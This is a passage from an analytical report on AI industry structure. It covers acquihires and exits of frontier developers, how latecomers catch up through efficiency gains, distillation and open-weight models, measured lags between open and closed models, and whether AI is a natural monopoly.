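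Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) gives the prices of several such deals. Microsoft paid $650 million in its deal with Inflection, and Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, which was building AI agents. In 2025 Google spent $2.4 billion on staff and technology from Windsurf, a maker of programming software. Within days, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 was much larger, at $20 billion, but Groq designs chips and should not be counted as an AI developer.

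The large company gets the people quickly and avoids a long merger review. The start-up's investors may do less well, and Radical Ventures warns that some of these deals limit how much money reaches them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice have investigated some of the deals, but Mint expected them to continue, partly because the Trump administration seemed likely to be softer on competition cases. Radical Ventures thinks scrutiny is growing and natural buyers are becoming scarcer. The two views are compatible because finding a willing buyer matters more to a start-up than lenient regulation.

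These deals make exits easy to miss. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all continued as companies, but a company that has lost its research leaders is unlikely to train another model near the frontier. Character.AI, for example, turned to other developers' models. Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs is cumulative, so it still includes two entries from Inflection.

### Retreats and returning staff

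Some developers stop training large models without any such deal. Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, among the most prominent Chinese start-ups of 2023, gave up very large training runs in early 2025 to concentrate on smaller models and business software. There is no merger filing in such cases, and the company may keep releasing models. It would be counted as an exit only if developers had to meet a rising standard of capability to remain in the count.

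A developer can also lose its founders one at a time. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, but both refused. According to Verdict, it then hired Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross in June 2025 and Thinking Machines co-founder Andrew Tulloch that October. Two more founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng followed them in July, within days of leaving Thinking Machines, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

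Thinking Machines is still operating and offers Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, but four of its co-founders left within about a year. H Company, a French start-up with $220 million in early funding, has lost three of its five co-founders. According to Verdict, even highly valued start-ups are unlikely to match what a company like Meta pays.

Large companies also lose people, and not only to start-ups. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) collected 14 publicly reported moves between AI laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Six researchers left Thinking Machines, four of them for OpenAI. Four left Google DeepMind in one week of June 2026, including Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back from Character.AI in the $2.7 billion deal two years earlier. The sample is very small and biased towards famous names, but it suggests that hiring a team does not secure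 it for long, which limits how much a company can gain by hiring away a rival's staff.

### The purchases of 2026

Outright purchases in 2026 changed who owns AI companies more than how many frontier developers there are. In February, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, according to Observer (2026). Musk controlled both companies, and xAI kept building models. In August, its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on one widely used index, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported.

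SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a popular programming assistant. Cursor had built much of its business on other developers' models, and OpenAI announced in August that it planned to cut off Cursor's access to OpenAI models. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Neither Cursor nor Hugging Face was a frontier developer, so the deals don't change the number of frontier developers. But Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, will also own the site where many smaller developers find models and distribute their own.

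### Would an investment bust leave fewer developers?

So far the exits have happened during a boom, when a failing start-up could usually find a buyer for its team. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler, 2026). American railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak accounted for nearly 5% of the country's economic output (Fortune, 2026). After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised many of the bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

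The argument works only if the dominant firms can survive a bust better than their rivals, and there is good reason to think they can. A neolab without revenue depends on its next funding round, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn money from other businesses. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) notes that they can also profit from their infrastructure whichever model a customer chooses. In a bust, these companies could hire staff and license technology at much lower prices than in a boom. Intense competition might speed this up. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes discounts of up to 75% on access to models in mid-2026, and presents the price war as a bet that the survivors will later dominate.

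Large companies would suffer too. Bloomberg Opinion expects OpenAI and Anthropic to spend a combined $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power by the end of 2030, and the cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in the two developers and in data centres to serve them. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that these cross-holdings could cause one firm's failure to set off others. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to its reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse such gains. A company can take a loss like that and still have cash to buy rivals, but its shareholders may be less willing to support the purchases.

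However, failed companies may release staff, chips and methods that newcomers can use. The three would probably be reused in quite different ways.

Staff are the least likely to help newcomers. Researchers who lose their jobs in a bust need funding to found a company, and this scenario assumes that investors have just stopped providing it. Even in the boom, most of the founders who left Thinking Machines went to OpenAI and Meta.

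Cheaper chips could help newcomers more, provided they have cash. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relayed a report by The Information that sellers were offloading servers and rental rates were falling. The head of Luma AI, which trains its own models, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Entrants would do best with both cheap chips and plentiful funding, but a real bust would make chips cheap and funding scarce. A cluster of AI chips also falls well behind newer ones within a few years, whereas the cables left behind by bankrupt telecommunications companies served the internet for decades.

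Methods and open-weight models would best survive a developer's bankruptcy, because copies that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could become the stranded assets that later innovators build on. The paper presents this as a counterpoint to its main argument that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time.

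Wheeler's warning therefore seems more convincing for frontier development than for AI development as a whole. After a bust, small developers could keep adapting models that have already been released, and might be able to rent chips cheaply. Training a new frontier model would still take a lot of money, and companies with other sources of income, such as Google, Meta, Alibaba, Xiaomi and DeepSeek's parent fund, would be best placed to provide it. The last three are Chinese, so a collapse of American venture capital could shift the balance between countries as well as between firms.

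The number of frontier developers may not fall when a dominant firm buys one. If Amazon bought Anthropic and kept training Claude, the number would stay the same, but there would be one fewer independent owner. If Google bought Anthropic, the number would fall by one, because Google is already a leading developer.

### Arrivals minus exits

Among all developers, arrivals far outnumber exits. The OECD's count of developers with a language model in active use rose by about 17 a year between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers that withdraw their models should drop out of that count, so the increase is already net of most exits. The count still includes companies that keep selling an old model after their researchers have left.

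The numbers are smaller near the frontier. At the start of 2023, perhaps four developers were within a year of the leader: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and, on a generous reading, Meta. By June 2026 there were at least nine, as Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and xAI had joined them. Mistral also came within a year of the leader in 2024 but had dropped out by June 2026, so there were six arrivals and one departure, a net gain of five in about three and a half years. Inflection came close before Microsoft hired its team, and counting it would add one arrival and one departure without changing the net gain. Xiaomi and Meituan came within a year of the leader in 2025 and might bring the total to eleven.

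None of these arrivals is a company founded after 2023. Newer companies may need more time. The successful entrants in the table took 15 to 37 months. At that pace, Discovery Loop would release its first competitive model between November 2027 and September 2029, if it aims to build a general-purpose model. Safe Superintelligence has already taken longer than Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did, although it never planned to release ordinary models along the way.

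Exits among the neolabs will probably also come late. Discovery Loop has raised about $28 million for each of its 43 staff, and a company with that much money can go a long time without results before it has to close or look for a buyer.

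## How do latecomers catch up with the leaders?

Reaching a given level of capability takes less compute the second time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

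A latecomer can save money through cheaper chips, more efficient methods, published research, experienced staff, other developers' open-weight models and the outputs of stronger models. The leaders can use most of these too, so a latecomer can narrow the gap much more easily than close it.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's money would need between six and seven years to afford what the leader buys today. Cheaper chips don't close the gap if the leader pays the same prices, because its money also buys more computation. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them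 than outside customers do.

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability produced by a given amount of training compute, has risen much faster than chips have become cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips would explain roughly a fourfold fall, so better methods would account for the remaining factor of about fifty.

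For language models, much of the gain may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to the move from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic data generated by other models. A newcomer still has to buy or make such data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Older estimates suggest that efficiency rose about threefold a year. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found this rate for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists similar figures, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Scher (2025) estimates 16-fold or 57-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might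 Actually be 60× per Year*, depending on how the results are averaged.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Mostly pre-training, judged by benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| All training, Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted mean | 57× | same data |

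Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, but the one for Epoch AI's best guess is a personal judgement, and the one for catch-up runs from the lowest to the highest result.

One reason the estimates differ is that the 2024 paper leaves out post-training. Reasoning training alone gave early reasoning models roughly a tenfold gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks. The newer estimates include part of this gain because they are based on the scores of finished models.

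Scher also asks a different question. Progress at the frontier means how much better methods help the leader. Catch-up progress means how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of capability falls, and it can be faster because followers know what is possible and can learn from the leader's model. Scher measures it like this:

1. Take a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
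2. Find the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Draw a line through their compute over time. Its slope is the yearly fall in the compute required.
4. Repeat for other scores and average the slopes.

The slopes vary widely, from a twofold fall a year at one score level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The 30,000-fold figure is based on a handful of models released within seven months. The median is little affected by such outliers, which is a good reason to prefer the median of 16 over the figure of 57.

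Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on models such as xAI's Grok 3, which used so much compute for what it could do that any later model looks efficient by comparison. Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, so Shah withdrew that objection. He maintained that developers may train newer models more heavily for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up, and forecast roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year on Scher's measure. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

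Differences between developers can also look like progress over time in statistical estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. This probably means that OpenAI's methods were already better than xAI's, rather than that methods in general improved fivefold in a month. At that rate, they would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

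A small developer that copies a leader's method may get only part of the leader's gain, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training to such methods. In its experiments, a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The experiments stop at $10^{18}$ FLOP, though, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

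### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues argue that one gain in efficiency has two effects. Let $i$ be the money a developer spends on training, $f_h$ the function that turns money into compute, and $f_a$ the function that turns compute into performance. The model's performance is then

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Every developer, including the biggest spender, also gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

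Suppose only the biggest spender can train a model that writes working software. As training becomes more efficient, a mid-sized company can train one, and later a university group can. By then the biggest spender has used the same improvements and its larger budget to train a better model. More developers now have the original capability, but the order of the three has not changed.

Latecomers can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders gain almost nothing from more compute and others catch up. Where there is no ceiling, Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to pull further ahead, because leaders increase their spending faster than others and keep their discoveries private.

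### How far behind should a follower be?

A rough calculation turns this argument into months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Assume that it alone determines capability, that the leader's compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, and that everyone's efficiency grows by a factor $e$. A follower that always has $1/G$ of the leader's compute then has a catch-up lag, in years, of

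$$L = \frac{\ln G}{\ln(g \times e)}$$

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with 1/25 of the leader's compute then trails by $\ln 25 / \ln 15 = 1.19$ years, or about 14 months. The lag stays constant as long as the follower grows at the same rate as the leader.

A follower whose compute never grows improves only through the threefold annual gain in efficiency. It needs $\ln 25 / \ln 3$, or about 2.9 years, to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has about 2,800 times its present effective compute. If the follower's spending is fixed instead, it gets more compute as chips become cheaper, and the wait falls to about 2.2 years.

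A lag of only four months corresponds to a compute gap of $15^{1/3}$, or about 2.5-fold. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lags and allows a larger gap:

| Efficiency gain per year | Lag with 1/25 of the leader's compute | Wait with fixed compute | Compute gap behind a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 14 months | 2.9 years | 2.5× |
| 6× | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.1× |
| 10× | 10 months | 1.4 years | 3.7× |

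Scher's 16-fold figure measures how fast followers' costs fall, not how fast the leader improves, so it belongs only in the third column, where it gives 1.2 years.

The calculation makes three strong assumptions: every developer has the same methods at the same time, nobody learns from anyone else's model, and training takes no time. In reality, a follower that learned the leader's method on release day would still need perhaps three months for its own training run.

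In practice, followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0 on its Capabilities Index and a speculative training compute estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. The formula predicts a lag of nearly 11 months for a compute gap that large. The slight difference in scores and the rough compute figures may explain part of the discrepancy, but Moonshot probably also had help that the formula leaves out.

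### Published methods and experienced staff

Newcomers can use a published method without having to discover it themselves. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. For example, after o1 appeared, several developers built reasoning models within months. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

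Leading developers publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers such as DeepSeek still publish some of their methods, and the leaders are free to use them.

A developer with a full description of a method still needs compute to make it work. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese followers, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove most of the need for experiments.

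Latecomers can catch up partly by hiring experienced researchers, who bring unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency gains by then spread mainly through people changing employers. Such a hire can save a latecomer months of failed experiments, but the latecomer still needs chips, and the leaders can usually pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

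Copying and hiring help a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. The leaders have roughly ten times as much compute as many Chinese and open-weight developers, and Epoch AI doubts that copying and hiring favour followers by anywhere near that much.

### Starting from another developer's model

A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training and spend its money on post-training. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Adapting a model is a cheap way for an organisation to build a team and gain experience, although it does not make the organisation a developer.

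The base model limits what a newcomer can do with it. Post-training can improve the model's reasoning or its use of software tools, but it is a poor way to add broad knowledge that pre-training left out. The newcomer also depends on someone else to release the next base model.

Distillation can add some of what the base lacks. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the results show how much depends on the size of the student:

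| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the smallest student is not far above that.

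The saving also depends on the test. Distillation saved these students several-fold in pre-training compute on GPQA, but more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that over a broad set of tasks distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, so a follower still has to build the systems for that.

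A gain of this size is enough to explain a short lag. By the formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about ten months. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag falls to four months.

### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic competes with all three, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Even if the companies did use Claude's outputs, that would not show how much the outputs helped them.

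Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be plenty, since developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he has also argued that distillation only partly explains why Chinese models keep up. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital similarly credits Chinese developers with strong researchers, substantial compute and good pre-trained models. It says distillation shortens the last and most expensive step from a strong base to a near-frontier system.

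Leaders could make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or selling their best models only to selected customers. Sequoia expects enforcement to slow large-scale distillation and raise its cost, but not to end it. If the leaders did stop it completely, the lag in the example above would grow from four months back to ten, which would hurt followers but not remove them from the field.

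### How far behind are they in practice?

The best open-weight models are three or four months behind the best closed ones, according to the most favourable measurements. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

The lag may be longer than four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the same data, reached 151.6 in April 2026. Closed models had passed that score five to eight months earlier, between August and November 2025.

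The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar lags when it tested models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that two Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was new, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier.

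Later measurements are towards the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months in October 2026 on hacking ability.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models can nearly double depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) records when closed and open-weight models first passed each score on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may have trained them on the public questions, or on many similar tasks, which raises their scores without making them equally good at unfamiliar work.

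The private tests have their own biases. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' set-ups may make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised closed models' scores. These problems probably explain some of the difference between private and public results, but the public benchmarks still seem to overstate followers' performance.

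A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable than the leading model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 3.4 months, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 60, and the lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. AISI gives a similar warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose hacking ability rose unusually fast.

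Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on some tests but not on others. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that it rivalled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested how well it could exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. If closed models refuse to write such attacks, a model trained on their outputs has few examples to learn from.

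The measurements differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The comparison of 17 benchmarks showed that it had widened since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the lag on Epoch AI's general index rose from three months to four.

Under the assumptions used earlier, a lag of four to six months means that the leaders have about 2.5 to 4 times as much effective compute as the followers, and a lag of eight to ten months means that they have 6 to 10 times as much. If the private benchmarks are the better guide, followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute have made up little of the difference through copying and distillation.

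### Why would a company give its weights away?

Publishing weights makes a model cheaper to adapt, which brings in users, and the developer can still charge for other services. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models and earns money by running them for customers on its cloud. However, publishing weights also risks helping rivals.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in a two-period economic model. In the first period, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, and a customer adapts the developer's model for its own product. A rival arrives in the second period. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but some of the published tools and information also make the rival's model easier to adopt. However, the more the customer uses the first model, the more it learns about that specific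 model and the more it loses by switching.

The best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

| Strategy | Learning | Fee | Openness | Customer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | weak | high | full | switches to the rival |
| Defend | stronger | high | restricted | stays |
| Dominate | strongest | low | greater, but still partial | stays |

A developer with little hope of keeping its customers therefore has the least to lose from openness. This may partly explain why followers release weights more readily than leaders. It also means a developer may become less open as its customers become worth keeping. The model is theoretical, and it fits free downloads only loosely, since a developer that gives its weights away can't charge a high fee for them.

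Companies have moved both towards and away from publishing model weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in 2026, although it reportedly planned to release open versions of later models. Baidu became more open, citing DeepSeek's example. Epoch AI also lists government strategy and chief executives' beliefs among the influences on these decisions, and these could change faster than the economics.

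If companies stopped publishing weights, newcomers would have to build on the last published models, which would fall further behind the leaders every month. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, would also become less useful because it needs a capable base model. Small developers and start-ups that adapt existing models would suffer most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai pre-train their own models and could carry on, although they would learn less from one another.

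A newcomer needs only one good open-weight model, so a single company that kept publishing such models could keep this route open. But that company might hold back its best model. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open-weight model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, more than nine points below GPT-5. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, newcomers would have to start from whatever models the leaders were willing to release.

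## Why might rising costs limit the number of frontier developers?

A latecomer can match last year's best model fairly cheaply, but matching the current leader takes a training run of similar size, and the largest runs cost more every year. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models has grown about 3.1-fold a year, and that Google's Gemini Ultra needed about $130 million of compute in 2023. At that rate the largest run would cost about $1.2 billion in 2025, $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. (Korinek and Vipra mention trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, which is slightly ahead of their own trend.)

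If costs rise faster than revenue, some developers will have to drop out. Some legal scholars and economists think AI could end up with a single supplier, as many railways and electricity grids did, while others expect competition to last.

### What would make AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If $C$ is the cost of producing a given output, this means that for any way of dividing the output between two firms,

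$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

Suppose training a model costs $F$ and each answer costs $c$. One developer can supply $Q$ answers for $F + cQ$, while two developers would spend $2F + cQ$ to supply the same number because each has to train a model. AI therefore meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly as long as the cost per answer doesn't rise with output. Much ordinary software would also meet this definition.

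Lawyers and economists disagree about how to apply the term "natural monopoly" to real industries. McNish (2026) complains that they have turned the concept into a "unicorn" that exists only in theory, and proposes a five-part test for deciding what to regulate.

How much a second developer would add to total costs depends on how expensive training is relative to serving the market. If training costs 1 and serving the whole market costs 5, one developer spends 6, while two spend 7 between them because each trains its own model, which is 17% more. If serving costs only 0.1, the totals are 1.1 and 2.1, so the second developer nearly doubles the cost.

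Four features of AI models could favour a single large developer, but they don't all bear on the definition:

| Feature | Effect | Condition it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| High training cost, low cost per extra use | More customers share one training cost | Economies of scale: average cost falls as output grows |
| One model has many uses | A law firm and a travel agency can share a base model | Economies of scope: one firm makes several products more cheaply than specialists |
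| Learning from user data | More users give the developer more data to improve its model | No cost condition, but it could draw all customers to one firm |
| Training cost is sunk | A developer that leaves the market can't recover it | None, but it makes entry riskier |

The best-known legal argument comes from Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), which found that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development costs and very strong network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Narechania conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electricity grid. That was a fair point in 2022, but it is less reassuring when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

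Korinek and Vipra put more weight on economies of scope. If a base model costs 100 and adapting it to one industry costs 5, a developer that serves three industries spends 115, while three specialists that each train their own base model spend 315 in total. The specialists could avoid most of that cost by adapting someone else's model, but then they would no longer be independent developers.

The cost of serving customers weakens the comparison with software. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Meta trained its LLaMA-65B model on chips worth $25 million. They also cite an estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers, at $200,000 each, to offer ChatGPT to everyone who uses its search engine Bing. That would cost over $4 billion. The two figures concern different models, and the second is an early guess,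 but a popular model can need far more hardware to serve than to train.

### How many developers can the market pay for?

Several developers can survive even where one would be cheapest, provided customers spend enough. Suppose customers spend $S$ in total, and each of $N$ identical developers pays a sunk cost $F$ before it sells anything. Each developer then has sales of $S/N$. In a standard textbook model of competition, the share of sales left after running costs is $1/N$, because more rivals push prices down. Each developer therefore earns

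$$\frac{S}{N} \times \frac{1}{N} = \frac{S}{N^2}$$

towards its sunk cost. New developers enter as long as this is more than $F$, and entry stops when the two are equal:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

| Customer spending, $S$ | Sunk cost, $F$ | Developers, $N$ | Sales per developer | Margin before sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 20% |

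In the first row, an eleventh developer would reduce each developer's earnings to 0.83, less than the sunk cost of 1. In the second, the market is four times as large but supports only twice as many developers, because competition has halved their margins. In the third, the sunk cost is 16 times as high, so the market supports only five developers even though customers spend four times as much as in the first row.

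The number of developers stays the same if customer spending and sunk costs grow at the same rate. If sunk costs tripled every year and customer spending doubled, the number would fall by about 18% a year. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

The result also depends on how hard developers compete on price. If models were identical and every customer chose the cheapest, prices would fall to the cost of running the model. A second developer could then never recover its training costs, so only one would survive. At the other extreme, if developers could keep a 10% margin however many there were, a market of 400 with a sunk cost of 1 could support 40 developers.

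Low prices are weak evidence that many developers will survive. Korinek and Vipra reported in late 2024 that leading developers' prices barely seemed to cover their running costs. They compared this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies entered the market and lost money for years until only one or a few remained.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more developers

The calculation so far treats the sunk cost as given, but developers choose how large a model to train. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) develops a theory of this kind of choice. A sunk cost is exogenous if technology fixes it, like the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous if firms decide how much to spend to attract customers, for example on advertising or research.

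Suppose a developer can spend an extra 3 on training and win customers worth 2% of the market, after running costs. In a market of 100 it gains 2, so the larger model isn't worth training. In a market of 400 it gains 8 for the same outlay, so it goes ahead, and its rivals must match it or lose customers. If each developer ends up spending 4% of the whole market's revenue, then $F = 0.04S$ and

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{0.04S}} = 5$$

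whatever the size of the market. Growth in customer spending then leads to better models rather than more developers.

*Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of the book, explains that the theory gives only a lower bound on concentration. Other factors, such as mergers, can make a market more concentrated than this.

Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that markets with exogenous sunk costs were the least concentrated, and that their minimum concentration fell faster as market size grew. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) similarly found that, in Chile, types of shop that probably advertise little were less concentrated in larger markets, while supermarkets were about equally concentrated in large and small ones.

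Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. Lieberman's *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* studied 31 chemical products and found that, after controlling for market size and the cost of entry, those with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers. A company that has already paid for a plant does better to keep running it as long as the price of its product covers the running costs. AI developers have a similar reason to keep selling a model they have already trained. But a model is out of date within months, while a chemical plant lasts for decades, so an AI developer must soon decide whether to pay for another model.

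AI research fits Sutton's theory fairly well. Developers have found that a model's performance improves predictably with training compute, in relationships known as scaling laws. Korinek and Vipra point out that scaling laws make investing in a larger model less risky. A developer that doubles its training compute can be reasonably confident of some improvement, whereas a drug company that doubles its research budget may get nothing for it.

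### What developers have spent

The sums that matter most for Sutton's theory are also the least certain. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, bring together several of the available figures:

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | over $100 million | Reported by OpenAI |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | just over $5 million | Published by DeepSeek |
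| Training GPT-5 (2025) | $500 million to $1 billion | Outside speculation |
| Serving ChatGPT's users | about $5 billion | Rough estimate |
| OpenAI's revenue (2025) | over $13 billion | Press forecast |

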